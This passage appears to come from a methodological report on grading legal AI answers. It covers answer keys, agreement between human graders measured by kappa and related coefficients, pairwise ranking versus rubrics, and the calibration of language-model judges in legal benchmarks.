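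Three answers to a question about company directors' authority reached the right result without naming section 1023/1 of the code, which the answer key treated as decisive. The grading regulation gives a correct result 0 or 1 point if the reasoning is unusable and 7 or 8 if it is good, but it does not say which applies when the decisive section is missing. One examiner gave the three answers 1, 1 and 2 points, while the other two examiners gave them between 6 and 8. Akarajaradwong and colleagues consider both readings of the regulation legitimate.

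They then gave 26 language models the same question, regulation, key and answers. On the three disputed answers, 22 of the models had average marks in or near the majority's range of 6 to 8: 16 were inside it, four were less than a point below and two were slightly above. Three others fell between the two readings. None of the models reproduced the strict examiner's minority reading. Only GPT-5.4 Nano came close, with an average of 2.3, but it gave one of the answers 5.5.

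An evaluator who saw only the models' marks would probably conclude that the answers were good and the question was uncontroversial. Adding more models would not correct this. Choosing the model whose marks are closest to the examiners' average would not help either, because that average already favours the majority.

The examiners' marks also show how much the error rate can depend on who reads the key. With a pass mark of five, which is close to the real exam's, the strict examiner would have failed six of the 15 answers (40%), including all three disputed ones. The other two examiners would have failed three (20%) and one (7%).

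The evidence about the minority reading is limited to one examiner and three answers to one question. The dispute was also about the value of an incomplete answer, so it is not evidence of how models grade a candidate who takes a minority view of the law. But one more sentence in the key could address the dispute by stating the maximum mark for an answer that omits section 1023/1. Evaluators can find such gaps by having two people grade a few trial answers before finalizing the key.

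### Ranking answers instead of marking them

Some legal work has too many acceptable answers to list. Guha argues in *LegalBench2* that quality in such work is continuous (answers are better or worse rather than right or wrong) and contested (experts can reasonably disagree about which is better). His benchmark covers tasks from litigation, transactions, arbitration, legal education and civil legal aid. Several expert attorneys choose which response they prefer from each pair, and their choices produce a ranking.

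Guha contrasts this with his earlier LegalBench, the Swiss exam questions in *LEXam* and Harvey's agent benchmark, all of which treat quality as something a grader can judge objectively. *Legal Research Bench* also belongs in this group because it requires agreed answers. These benchmarks can measure how many answers fail, but not how well a model would advise a client on whether to settle or how hard to push in a negotiation.

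There is some evidence that comparisons capture quality better than rubrics do. In a study that Nagl describes, attorneys judged answers written at three levels of quality. They recovered the order of the levels almost perfectly when they compared answers in pairs, but barely when they used rubrics. The researchers had created the levels by prompting models, and the answers became better or worse in every respect at once. Real answers are harder to rank, because one may have the better argument while another has the right deadline.

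A ranking also does not provide an error rate. If two answers to the tenant both leave out the forwarding-address exception, one still ranks higher. An attorney might prefer a fluent answer with a mistake they did not notice. If three attorneys prefer one answer and two prefer the other, a single ranking does not show how close the vote was. Guha proposes separate leaderboards for individual attorneys, which would preserve these differences but make it harder to say which model is best.

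The two methods work well together. An evaluator can first fail any answer that misses something every competent lawyer would include, then ask attorneys to rank the rest. In the tenant's case, an answer that misses the exception would fail, and attorneys would consider the tone of her letter to the landlord when ranking the answers that pass.

### Specialist and little-documented law

Answer keys are harder to write for small jurisdictions, local rules, lower courts and technical fields. When a model appears to do badly in these areas, the evaluator has to determine whether the model lacks knowledge of the law, the model cannot find the sources, or the grader or the key is wrong.

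Testing a model under several conditions helps separate the first two. *NitiBench+* compares a model's answers from memory, with a tool for searching the law in force on the relevant date, and with the sections the court used. The table shows scores out of ten for four of its 33 models on 500 cases.

| Model | From memory | With search | With the court's sections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 7.40 | 7.78 | 8.04 |
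| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 3.79 | 6.39 | 6.38 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 3.66 | 4.57 | 5.16 |
| Qwen3-8B | 1.17 | 0.96 | 2.57 |

DeepSeek had learned little Thai law, but the search tool made up for it completely. Searching helped Gemma less, and a better search would have helped it more. Qwen3-8B never used the tool, and it scored poorly even when given the right sections, so it also had trouble applying them. Claude Fable 5.1 did almost as well from memory as with help, which shows that the best models can learn the law of a smaller jurisdiction. The court decisions are public, though, so it may have memorized some of the rulings as well as the statutes.

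Claude Fable 5.1 lost about two points out of ten even with the right statutory sections, so neither not knowing them nor failing to find them can explain the loss. The model may have applied the law badly, or it may have given good answers that the key did not allow. To find out, the evaluator needs a specialist to read a sample of the low-scoring answers, preferably before seeing the key.

A subject can also seem difficult because its law has changed. Narcotics was one of the three lowest-scoring of the 17 areas of Thai law. In 69 of its 74 cases in the full benchmark, the court had applied law that has since been repealed, so knowing the current code was little help. Public employment law had the lowest average score, 4.11, compared with 4.86 for natural resources and licensing. Administrative law cases often depend on decrees and regulations outside the main codes, each with its own history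 of changes.

The law in technical fields is also spread across several documents. In South Korea, a fire-safety act leaves details to a decree, the decree leaves them to a rule, and the rule leaves them to a technical standard. One question in Chae and colleagues' test asks whether an open corridor counts towards the floor area used to decide if a storey is "windowless", which can determine whether it needs sprinklers. The fire-safety decree defines a windowless storey but relies on a building decree for the definition of floor area. A search for the words in the question may find the fire-safety decree but miss the building decree.

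Across all 876 questions, a keyword search found only 23% of the relevant provisions in its first ten results. The best general-purpose method found 54%, and following the citations between provisions raised this to 55%. A model judge then graded answers from GPT-4o, a 2024 model, against the agency's replies. It accepted 24.5% of the answers GPT-4o gave from memory, 44.0% when GPT-4o received five search results, and 59.0% when GPT-4o received the right provisions. Better searching could therefore have raised the acceptance rate by about 15 percentage points. The judge probably rejected some of the remaining 41% wrongly, because it was stricter than human reviewers.

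A 2022 reform split the national fire-safety code in two, but search engines often still rank pages about the old code first, and models trained before the reform repeat obsolete standards. To avoid outdated law, Chae and colleagues collected the laws as they stood on 30 April 2025.

Evidence about lower courts is scarcer. Dahl and colleagues tested models on cases from all three levels of the American federal courts and found that the models did better on newer and better-known cases and on more prominent jurisdictions. They warn that such models could give users a falsely uniform picture of the law, for example by being more accurate on California's law than on Wyoming's. The models they tested are now old, and *NitiBench+* covers only high courts, so it can't be used to update the finding.

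Whoever writes the key may have as much trouble finding a county court's filing rules as the model does. A rule might exist only on a notice at the courthouse, or be an unwritten practice of the clerk's. A lawyer from the state capital could then write a key that looks authoritative and is wrong. The evaluator should ask someone who practises in that court and record who confirmed the rule and when. The low pass rate for family law in *Legal Research Bench* is similarly hard to interpret. Much American family law varies by state, so any of the three explanations could contribute.

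### When non-specialists may grade

Specialists are expensive, and a small field may have only a few. Two of the researchers on the fire-safety study graded GPT-4o's answers themselves and agreed closely. Chae and colleagues say the graders could do this without specialist legal knowledge because they had the agency's official answer and the relevant provisions for every question.

That is a good argument when an answer matches the key. Someone with no legal training can see that the agency measures floor area from the centre of the walls and the model from the inside. But close agreement shows only that both people compared the texts the same way, and if the official reply were wrong, they would agree on the wrong grade.

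An agency may misread its own rules in an official reply, and a court may later disagree with it. The reply may also be out of date. According to the audit in *NitiBench+*, the fire-safety benchmark records the date of its laws but not those of its individual questions. Checking citations against the law of April 2025 should catch a reply that cites an abolished code, but it might miss one that cites a provision whose content changed while its number stayed the same.

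Non-specialists also struggle to grade answers that contain more than the answer key does. Chae and colleagues found that their model judge tended to give such answers a failing grade when the agency's reply was short. A non-specialist may be more generous, but cannot know whether an extra exception is real.

Law students are a possible compromise. In Le's study of Vietnamese statutes, two students from a trained group of five checked each explanation separately, and the group settled any disagreements. Each explanation concerned one known article, so the students did not have to find the governing law first.

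Non-specialists can grade narrow questions if they have the sources and a current answer from a competent authority. They should pass an answer that matches the key and fail one that plainly contradicts a settled rule. They should refer any other answer to a specialist, because only a specialist can tell a mistake from a defensible alternative.

### Answers that nobody can grade

Sometimes no specialist is available, or the specialist cannot obtain the source. A grader who has to choose between "correct" and "incorrect" will then guess, and the guess will look like any other grade in the results. A third label, "cannot be determined", prevents this.

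The label is for answers that the grader cannot assess, which is different from answers about unsettled law. If the courts disagree about email addresses and the model explains the disagreement well, the answer is correct. The label applies if the model cites an unpublished county court ruling that the grader cannot obtain.

Chae and colleagues tested whether models could recognise a similar gap in their own information. They had GPT-4o generate multiple-choice questions that required two linked provisions, and kept 3,395 after filtering. They then withheld one provision and offered "cannot be determined" as an option. GPT-4o chose that option 72% of the time, while four open-weight models chose it 43% to 54% of the time and otherwise picked an answer they could not support. But GPT-4o also chose it for 13% of the questions when it had both provisions. Graders may also overuse the label to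 avoid hard decisions, so they should have to record what information is missing.

Suppose a grader marks 100 answers from Tool A and finds 72 correct and 18 wrong, but can't determine whether the other 10 are correct. The error rate could be anywhere from 18%, if all ten are correct, to 28%, if all ten are wrong. Leaving them out gives 18 wrong answers out of 90, or 20%, but this assumes that they are wrong as often as the rest. That assumption is doubtful if most of them concern local rules or obscure courts, where models may make more mistakes.

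The range can also show that a comparison between tools is less certain than it looks. Tool B has 24 wrong answers out of 100 and only two that the grader cannot mark as right or wrong.

| Tool | Wrong | Cannot be determined | Lowest error rate | Leaving them out | Highest error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 18 | 10 | 18% | 20.0% | 28% |
| B | 24 | 2 | 24% | 24.5% | 26% |

Tool A looks better if the evaluator leaves out the undetermined answers, but it could be worse if most of them are wrong. Suppose a specialist grades six of Tool A's ten undetermined answers and finds four wrong. The range for its error rate narrows to between 22% and 26%, which still does not settle which tool is better. If the other four answers depend on court records that nobody can obtain, the evaluator should publish the range.

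## Using human graders and measuring their disagreement

A specialist can settle a doubtful grade only if other specialists would usually give the same one. Magesh and colleagues checked this for their own results. Three people had shared the grading. A fourth then graded a random sample of 48 answers using only the written criteria, without seeing the first grades or discussing them with anyone. The fourth person's grades matched the first ones for 41 of the 48 answers, or 85.4%.

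### Percentage agreement and kappa

Percentage agreement is the share of answers to which two graders give the same label. It is easy to understand, but two people who chose labels at random would also agree some of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement depends on how often each grader uses each label. If two graders each call 80% of answers correct and 20% wrong, they would agree by chance on 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of them. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means as much agreement as chance would produce, and a negative value means less.

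Magesh and colleagues report a kappa of 0.77. Rearranging the formula gives the chance agreement:

(0.854 − 0.77) / (1 − 0.77) ≈ 0.37

The graders would have agreed on about 37% of the answers, or 18 of the 48, by chance. That is close to the 33% expected if they had used the three labels equally often, so no single label dominated the sample. The result is good for legal grading, but 48 answers is a small sample, and the true rate of agreement could plausibly be anywhere from 73% to 93%. Kappa also weights all disagreements equally, even though a disagreement over whether an answer is accurate or incomplete doesn't affect the hallucination rate, while one over whether it is hallucinated does.

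Other measures suit marks on a scale. The intraclass correlation is the share of the variation in marks that comes from differences between the answers rather than from differences between graders or chance. Weighted kappa gives large gaps between marks more weight than small ones, and Krippendorff's alpha works with any number of graders. An ordinary correlation is less suitable because it doesn't account for how strict graders are. Nagl points out that it can be perfect even if every mark is three points too high, which could change who passes.

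### Why kappa can be low when most answers are good

In an invented example, two graders mark 100 answers as correct or wrong. Kappa and Gwet's coefficient both measure how much the graders agree beyond chance, but they estimate chance agreement differently.

| Situation | Both say correct | Both say wrong | Disagree | Agreement | Kappa | Gwet's coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half the answers are bad | 45 | 45 | 10 | 90% | 0.80 | 0.80 |
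| Few answers are bad | 88 | 2 | 10 | 90% | 0.23 | 0.89 |
| Few are bad, and one grader passes everything | 93 | 0 | 7 | 93% | 0.00 | 0.92 |

The graders agree on 90% of the answers in each of the first two rows. But in the second row each grader marks 93 answers correct, so the chance agreement used to calculate kappa is 87%, and the observed 90% is only slightly higher. Gwet's coefficient is based on the assumption that chance agreement is low when one label dominates, which gives a chance agreement of 13% here.

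Two legal studies prefer Gwet's coefficient for this reason. In *From Judgments to Issues*, Piccioli, Santin and colleagues (2026) had two experts with doctorates in tax law rate a model's summaries of Italian tax judgments from 1 to 5. For the form of the summaries, the experts gave the same score in 78.6% of cases and never differed by more than a point. Nearly all the scores were 4 or 5, so kappa was −0.11, while Gwet's coefficient was 0.98. In *LP-Eval*, Xu, Lindholm and colleagues (2026) had a law student and a researcher with a law doctorate rate 100 statements of law that models had drawn from decisions of the EU's Court of Justice. Most ratings were the highest possible, and the paper gives Gwet's coefficient as 0.96 in one place and 0.94 in another.

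In such cases, a low kappa is misleading about whether the graders usually agree, but it is a useful warning about the error rate, which depends on the few answers that fail. In the table's second row, each grader calls seven answers wrong, but only two answers are called wrong by both. In the third row, the second grader may not have read the answers at all, yet Gwet's coefficient is higher than in the second row. Something similar may have happened on a small scale in Xu and colleagues' data. Only five of the 100 statements were invalid, all because they lacked the same required component, and that component was a significant source of disagreement between the two raters.

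An evaluator should publish the counts behind the agreement coefficient, especially how many answers one grader called wrong and how many of those the other grader also called wrong.

### How closely lawyers agree

The best-known evidence is old. In a 1968 study that Nagl describes, 17 American law professors graded the same essays without a scoring guide. The reliability of a single professor's grades, measured by intraclass correlation, was 0.58, while that of the average of all 17 was 0.96. The second figure follows from the first by a standard formula for the average of k graders, where r is the reliability of one:

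k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

With r = 0.58, averaging two graders' scores would give a reliability of 0.73, three 0.81 and five 0.87, so most of the benefit comes from the first few extra graders. But a reliability of 0.96 means only that another panel of similar professors would give nearly the same grades. If they all favoured the same irrelevant feature, averaging would preserve the bias. Nagl cites studies in which longer answers and those with more legal jargon received higher grades, and language models tend to write long answers with a lot of jargon.

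In a more recent German study, 15 or 16 examiners graded each of 15 scripts from a mock exam for beginners. They had a model solution but no scheme for allocating points. On the 18-point German scale, the highest and lowest grades for the same script were 6.47 points apart on average. This gap grows with the number of examiners. If the grades followed a bell curve, two randomly chosen examiners would differ by about two points on average.

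The table shows five newer results. Nagl reports the first three, including one from BenGER, a set of German case solutions he helped create. Lee, On and colleagues (2025) report the last one in *Evaluating Legal Reasoning Traces with Legal Issue Tree Rubrics*, where they tested how well models predict the outcomes of Korean court cases.

| Test | Graders | Measure | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
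| LEXam | Three experts on Swiss exam answers | Weighted kappa | 0.49 |
| BenGER | Three reviewers who graded blind, 45 answers | Intraclass correlation, one grader | 0.63 |
| Legal Research Bench | Attorneys applying yes-or-no criteria | Kappa | 0.64 |
| Magesh and colleagues | First graders and a fourth, with written definitions | Kappa | 0.77 |
| Lee and colleagues | Two groups of Korean lawyers, 44 problems | Krippendorff's alpha | 0.87 |

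The measures differ, so the ranking is only a rough guide. Still, it makes sense that Lee and colleagues' lawyers agreed most, because they did not have to decide whether the court was right, a question on which they might have disagreed. Their rubric listed the issues the court had decided, and for each one they checked whether the answer mentioned it and reached the court's conclusion. The researchers also chose only cases in which the law left the judge no discretion over the final order, and gave half of the points for predicting that order.

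### Why graders disagree

Some disagreements between graders come from mistakes that an evaluator can prevent, while others reflect the state of the law. The table uses answers to the tenant to illustrate five causes of disagreement.

| Cause | Example | What helps |
|---|---|---|
| Different knowledge | Only one grader knows of a ruling that an email address counts | A current answer key, or a specialist |
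| Different strictness | Both notice a missing citation, but only one fails the answer | A fixed pass mark and practice on shared answers |
| Different readings of a criterion | "Make sure your landlord can reach you" counts as the exception for only one grader | Precise wording with borderline examples |
| Real legal disagreement | Each grader follows a different court on email addresses | A rubric that accepts both views |
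| Carelessness | One grader never opens section 21 | A second grader, and a required note on each source |

A good rubric can remove most disagreements about what a criterion means, and many that come from gaps in knowledge. Nagl reports that the three examiners' overall agreement on the Thai bar exam answers was only 0.36 by Krippendorff's alpha, but 0.75 where the grading regulation was explicit. In another German mock exam, a point scheme reduced the spread of marks from 5.25 to 2.94 points, although different groups of examiners graded with and without it.

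Differences in strictness are harder to remove. Nagl cites research in which graders who shared a rubric still differed in strictness, and a study of law marking in which shared criteria produced consistent marks only when the markers also met to compare their standards. Splitting answers into separate points, as LeMAJ does, helped experts agree on what was correct but barely helped them agree on what was relevant.

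Grader training should not remove real legal disagreement. Telling every grader to follow the same Westmark court would raise kappa without improving the grades.

The pattern of disagreements can help identify the cause. If one grader is nearly always harsher, the cause is probably a difference in strictness. If the disagreements concentrate on a few questions, the evaluator should check the wording of the criteria and the law. If they are scattered, carelessness is more likely. In Piccioli and colleagues' study, one expert found 47 legal issues in 20 judgments, and the other found 37 of those and no others. Two careless readers would each have missed some issues that the other found, so these two probably had different ideas of what counts as a separate issue.

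### JudgmentBench

Lawyers might be better at comparing two answers than at scoring one. *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, May 2026) tested this and is the source of the earlier finding that attorneys ordered answers better by comparison than with rubrics. It includes 30 tasks from Harvey's private test set, 16 on transactions and 14 on litigation. One task was to revise an indemnification clause in a client's favour, and another was to prepare questions for a first client interview.

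Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 50 responses to each task at each of three levels of quality. The prompt set the level by telling the model to be "excellent", "good" or "intermediate" in six respects, including precision, completeness and willingness to take a position. For each task, practising attorneys with a median of ten years' experience received one response from each level. They alternated between two methods from task to task, either scoring all three responses against Harvey's rubric or choosing the better response in each of the three possible pairs. The attorneys produced 1,539 rubric scores and 1,530 pairwise choices in about 242 hours.

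For each task, the researchers pooled the attorneys' judgments to rank the three levels, then compared this ranking with the intended one using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if the orders are identical, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and 0 on average for random orders. The correlation was 0.908 for pairwise choices and 0.150 for rubrics, a difference of 0.758 (95% confidence interval 0.494 to 1.021). Comparisons were also faster, taking a median of 1.9 minutes each, against 4.7 for a rubric score.

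The rubrics probably did poorly because they measured something different from what the prompts had changed. Yang and colleagues suggest that experienced lawyers recognise qualities, such as persuasive force, that are hard to list in advance. A shortage of graders is an unlikely explanation, since each level of each task received about 17 rubric scores on average, as many as the professors gave each essay in 1968. Differences in strictness are also unlikely to explain the result. Every attorney who scored a task scored all three levels, so a strict one would have lowered the scores for all three.

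But the intended order may not match the order of legal quality. Harvey's rubrics deduct points for hallucinations, so if a response meant to be excellent contained an invented case, an attorney using the rubric should have marked it down. In the experiment, that lower score would have counted against the rubric.

Yang and colleagues acknowledge that rubrics might do better on real work, which mixes strengths and weaknesses. The prompts may also have left stylistic signs that attorneys could recognise without checking the law. A practising attorney with over 30 years' experience found the differences realistic, which is somewhat reassuring but does not rule out either problem.

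The experiment also can't show how often two attorneys would prefer the same response, because no two attorneys compared the same pair. There were so many versions that different attorneys rarely saw the same one. The researchers could calculate agreement for 206 overlapping rubric scores, where it was a moderate 0.442.

The time saved by comparing responses instead of scoring them depends on how many there are. Three responses need three scores or three comparisons, but ten need ten scores or 45 comparisons. At the median times, comparing every pair takes as long as scoring each response when there are about six. Evaluators can skip some pairs, but the ranking is then less certain.

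Yang and colleagues suggest using comparisons by default and rubrics when an evaluator needs to know why one response is better. This is reasonable for ranking models but not for measuring errors, because a preference doesn't include reasons, and neither preferences nor rankings provide an error rate.

### A grading procedure

The following steps keep avoidable disagreements to a minimum and measure what remains.

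1. Write the grading rules, with an example of each label and of the borderline cases. Then ask someone who did not help to write them to grade a few answers. If that person cannot apply the rules without asking questions, they are incomplete.
2. Run a shared pilot on answers that will not be in the test. Piccioli and colleagues' experts discussed ten judgments together, annotated ten more separately, and used their differences to finish the guidelines.
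3. Hide the name of the tool that wrote each answer and shuffle the order. Graders should also work without seeing one another's grades. Some tools have a recognisable layout, so it helps to convert every answer to plain text, keeping the links.
4. Have a second person grade a random sample that includes both passes and fails. Piccioli and colleagues did this for 20 of their 50 judgments, and Magesh and colleagues for 48 of 808 answers, or about 6%. If only one answer in ten is wrong, a sample of 48 will contain about five wrong ones, which is too few to show whether graders find the same errors.
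5. Calculate agreement before the graders discuss their differences. Afterwards, it would mostly measure how well they persuade each other.
6. Send each disagreement to an adjudicator, preferably a specialist in that area of law, who reads both graders' reasons and decides. Discussion between the two graders is cheaper, but the more senior or confident one may win. The adjudicator should also record the cause, so that the evaluator can correct any unclear rule.
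7. In a long project, slip in some answers with known grades. Nagl describes this as a way for high-stakes exams to notice when a grader has become stricter or more lenient.

Having two people grade every answer independently is better still. According to Nagl, the new American bar exam, NextGen, does this for written answers, with adjudication. It doubles the cost of grading, so it makes most sense for a small test or one used to decide whether a product is safe to release.

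### Majority vote, several accepted grades, or the spread

When graders still disagree, an evaluator can take a majority vote, accept more than one grade, or report the spread.

A majority vote needs at least three graders and gives each answer one label. Drozdov and colleagues' attorneys voted this way on a sample of criteria. The method works well against occasional carelessness, because two attentive graders outvote a careless one. But the majority can also outvote a grader who was the only one to open section 21, or who holds a defensible minority view, like the strict Thai examiner.

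Accepting a set of grades means recording every reasonable grade for an answer, which may include both "correct" and "wrong", and counting the answer as an error only if no reasonable grader would pass it. This suits questions on which the courts disagree. Nagl also recommends it for checking model judges, citing research in which judges chosen for how well they matched a single forced label performed up to 31% worse. A careless pass could be counted as a reasonable one, so an adjudicator should first decide which grades someone could defend.

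Reporting the spread means publishing the error rate under each grader or each voting rule. This shows the full range of results, but a buyer who wants one figure has to choose which grader or rule to use.

The choice can change the error rate a great deal. Suppose three lawyers grade the same 100 answers:

| Graders who call the answer wrong | Answers |
|---|---|
| None | 70 |
| One | 14 |
| Two | 7 |
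| All three | 9 |

These numbers are invented, but the level of agreement is realistic. Any two of the lawyers agree on 86% of the answers on average, almost the same as in Magesh and colleagues' check. The error rate is:

- 30% if one grader is enough to make an answer wrong (14 + 7 + 9)
- 16% if most graders must call it wrong (7 + 9)
- 9% if all of them must

The highest rate is more than three times the lowest, although the answers and grades are the same. The number of graders also matters, because adding a fourth could raise the first rate or lower the last, but not the reverse.

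In a study by Piccioli and colleagues, the model missed 24.5% of the legal issues that either of two experts had found, but 15.9% if an issue counted only when both had found it. Two experts read only 20 of the 50 judgments, so the gap might have been wider if both had read them all.

The one-grader rule misses the fewest dangerous answers, so it suits a search whose results someone will recheck. The unanimous rule gives a cautious minimum error rate, which suits a public accusation that a product is unreliable. For an ordinary error rate, a majority vote is a reasonable default if the evaluator cannot afford adjudication.

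Adjudication can still change which answers count as errors, even if the total hardly moves. Suppose a specialist reviews the 21 answers on which the three lawyers were split:

| Votes for "wrong" | Answers | Really wrong | Really correct | Law unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 14 | 4 | 7 | 3 |
| Two | 7 | 4 | 1 | 2 |

Including the nine that all three lawyers failed, 17 answers are wrong, an error rate of 17%. The rate by majority vote was 16%, but the majority passed four wrong answers and failed three that were correct or defensible. A developer who used the majority's labels to fix the tool would miss those four errors and might try to correct the other three answers unnecessarily.

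## Using a language model as the grader

Drozdov and colleagues had 5,369 answers to grade, one from each of thirteen models to each of 413 questions. At about nine criteria per answer, that required roughly 50,000 yes-or-no verdicts, far more than a few lawyers could give. A model judge makes grading on this scale practical, but its mistakes become part of the measured error rate.

### What the judge receives

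In the simplest design, the judge grades the answer with only the question to go on. It then has to supply the law itself, which for the tenant's answer means Westmark's deadline, the exception and what section 21 covers. Nagl cites research in which judges without a reference answer agreed with experts only on questions the judges could answer themselves, so this design is weakest on hard questions. In one German study he describes, open models graded criminal-law scripts using a few graded examples but no solution or rubric, and their marks had almost no correlation with the human ones.

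A second design adds general criteria, such as accuracy and completeness, which are the same for every question. These describe what to look for but don't state the law. Enguehard and colleagues compared LeMAJ with a judge of this kind, whose scores had a correlation of only 0.02 to 0.08 with those of legal experts. General criteria work better alongside a reference solution. The judge in BenGER, the set of German case solutions, used ten general criteria and a reference solution, and its marks had a correlation of 0.76 with the average of three human graders' marks.

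With a reference answer, the judge can compare texts instead of relying on its memory of the law. But a reference answer usually follows one line of reasoning. BenGER's judge disagreed with human graders most about presentation and about results that the writer had reached through different reasoning from the reference solution's.

The fourth design gives the judge a rubric written for the question, often as yes-or-no criteria. Nagl concludes that such task-specific content raises agreement with human graders more than anything else does. Yes-or-no verdicts also agree with human verdicts better than scores on finer scales do. But the benefit depends on the quality of the rubric, and in comparisons so far, model-written rubrics have been worse than expert-written ones.

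### How much a rubric helps

*GradeLegal* (Al Zubaer, Wendlinger and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed test of these designs in law. In it, 27 models graded 71 take-home solutions to a criminal-law case and 16 mock-exam solutions to a public-law case, all by German students. Each model graded them with neither a sample solution nor a rubric, with one of the two, and with both. The table shows four models' agreement with the human grades, measured by weighted kappa.

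| Judge | Case | Neither | Solution | Rubric | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Public law | 0.58 | 0.79 | 0.85 | 0.91 |
| GPT-5 | Criminal law | 0.31 | 0.39 | 0.56 | 0.60 |
| GPT-5.2 | Public law | 0.36 | 0.62 | 0.69 | 0.87 |
| GPT-5.2 | Criminal law | 0.31 | 0.47 | 0.30 | 0.43 |
| Mistral Large 3 | Public law | 0.11 | 0.42 | 0.71 | 0.79 |
| Mistral Large 3 | Criminal law | 0.07 | 0.21 | 0.27 | 0.35 |
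| GPT-5.1 | Public law | 0.60 | 0.47 | 0.40 | 0.36 |
| GPT-5.1 | Criminal law | 0.18 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.09 |

Given both the solution and the rubric, 25 of the 27 models agreed better with the human grades in public law than they did with neither, as did 23 in criminal law. The rubric helped GPT-5 and Mistral more than the solution did. GPT-5.2 gained from the solution in criminal law but not from the rubric. GPT-5.1 is the most striking exception to the general improvement. In public law, it had the highest agreement of any model when it received neither document, but the lowest of these four models when it received both.

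These results come from one case in each field, and 16 scripts is a very small sample. When the researchers assigned random grades to those scripts, kappa averaged 0.07 with a standard deviation of 0.37, so small differences between judges in public law could easily be due to chance. The lower agreement in criminal law is also hard to interpret, because the scripts were about four times as long and the rubric came from a legal expert who may have weighted the points differently from the instructor.

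American evidence supports the same conclusion. In *Grading Machines*, Cope, Frankenreiter and colleagues (2026) compared a model's grades with those of law professors. According to Nagl, they used 205 student scripts from four final exams. GPT-5's grades correlated with the professor's at 0.78 to 0.93 when it had the professor's rubric, and at 0.66 to 0.80 when it did not. More elaborate methods, such as scoring each element of the rubric separately, did not improve the results. On the one question that a professor regraded, the two sets of human grades were closer to each other than to the model's, but the difference was not statistically significant.

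When the researchers reviewed the largest gaps between the model's grades and the professor's, they found that both had made mistakes. An agreement rate calculated from unreviewed human grades can therefore make a judge look worse than it is. A judge can also be useful even when people do all the official grading, because it can flag answers for them to recheck.

### Correcting the error rate

A judge can agree with people on most answers and still report a very different error rate. In the Korean fire-safety test, GPT-4o judged its own answers against the agency's replies, and two of the researchers graded answers by hand. Chae and colleagues report these results:

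| | Humans: correct | Humans: wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge: correct | 61.2% | 0.9% | 62.1% |
| Judge: wrong | 10.8% | 27.1% | 37.9% |
| Total | 72.0% | 28.0% | 100% |

The judge agreed with the humans on 88.3% of answers. But its grades gave an error rate of 37.9%, compared with 28.0% from the humans' grades, because nearly all of its mistakes were correct answers that it marked wrong. The few wrong answers it passed tended to be generic ones that left out a necessary detail, such as the Ministry of National Defense.

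An evaluator can correct for this using two properties of the judge. Its sensitivity is the share of wrong answers that it fails, here 27.1 / 28.0 = 96.8%. Its specificity is the share of correct answers that it passes, here 61.2 / 72.0 = 85.0%. If the true error rate is e, the judge fails a share e × sensitivity of all answers rightly and a share (1 − e) × (1 − specificity) wrongly. The error rate it reports is the sum of the two:

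reported rate = e × sensitivity + (1 − e) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for e gives:

e = (reported rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

For the fire-safety answers, this is (0.379 + 0.850 − 1) / (0.968 + 0.850 − 1) = 0.229 / 0.818, or 28%.

The formula was certain to give 28% here because the sensitivity and specificity come from the same answers. It becomes useful when the judge has graded many more answers than people have. The next table shows the result of applying it to GPT-4o's results on all 876 questions, assuming that the judge was equally accurate in all three conditions.

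| What GPT-4o received | Error rate reported by the judge | Corrected error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (answers from memory) | 75.5% | 74% |
| Five search results | 56.0% | 50% |
| The right provisions | 41.0% | 32% |

The correction is largest in the last row, where there are more correct answers for the judge to fail by mistake. It also increases the gap between the last two rows from 15 percentage points to 18. An imperfect judge makes systems look more alike than they are because it multiplies every difference by the formula's denominator, here 0.818.

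The correction can fail for a new model. This judge tended to fail answers that contained more detail than a short official reply. Suppose a wordier model has the same true error rate as GPT-4o, 28%, but the judge passes only 75% of its correct answers instead of 85%. The judge will report an error rate of 45%, and the correction with the old specificity will give 37%. The new model would then look worse than GPT-4o even though it is equally good. GPT-4o might also have graded its own answers differently from those of other models.

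A new kind of question can cause the same problem, since a judge that grades answers about floor areas accurately may be less accurate on conflicting court decisions. If this judge marked fewer than 15% of answers as wrong, the formula would give a negative error rate, which would mean that either the judge's specificity had changed or the sample was too small.

The human grades may also be wrong. The formula estimates the error rate the human graders would have reported, so it cannot correct a mistake that both they and the judge took from an outdated official reply.

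### Checking a judge against lawyers

Drozdov and colleagues tested three language models as judges before choosing one for *Legal Research Bench*. Three lawyers and the three models each gave verdicts on 341 criteria, for 45 answers to 15 questions. The researchers treated the lawyers' majority verdict as correct.

| Grader | Agreement | Kappa | Wrongly passed | Wrongly failed | Criteria failed in total |
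|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 87.4% | 0.715 | 5.6% | 7.0% | 33.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 87.4% | 0.726 | 2.9% | 9.7% | 39.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 86.5% | 0.708 | 3.2% | 10.3% | 39.3% |
| Lawyers | 83.4% | 0.644 | – | – | 32.3% (majority) |

They chose GPT-5.4, although Gemini had a slightly higher kappa. That was sensible, because GPT-5.4's two kinds of mistake nearly cancel out. Gemini agreed with the lawyers just as often, but it would have raised the share of failed criteria from 32% to 39%.

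The table compares each judge with the majority of three lawyers, but compares the lawyers only with one another. Because a majority is a steadier standard than one person, the judges' better results in the table don't establish that they are more reliable than the lawyers.

Suppose each lawyer is right on 91% of criteria and their mistakes are independent. Two lawyers would then agree on about 84% of criteria, close to the measured 83.4%. The majority of three lawyers would be right on about 98%, and a fourth, equally accurate lawyer would agree with that majority on about 89%. GPT-5.4 agreed with the majority on 87.4%, which is slightly lower, so it seems about as reliable as one lawyer, but there is no good evidence that it is better.

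Drozdov and colleagues are also inconsistent about the 83.4%, which their text gives as the lawyers' agreement with the majority and their table gives as the agreement between pairs of lawyers. The table is probably right. When one of three lawyers dissents, the other two still match the majority, so the text's version would mean that pairs of lawyers agreed on only about 67% of criteria. That is not much better than the 56% expected by chance, and it does not fit a kappa of 0.644. If the table is right, the average lawyer matched the majority on about 92% of criteria, more than any of the judges did, although each lawyer's own vote helped to form that majority.

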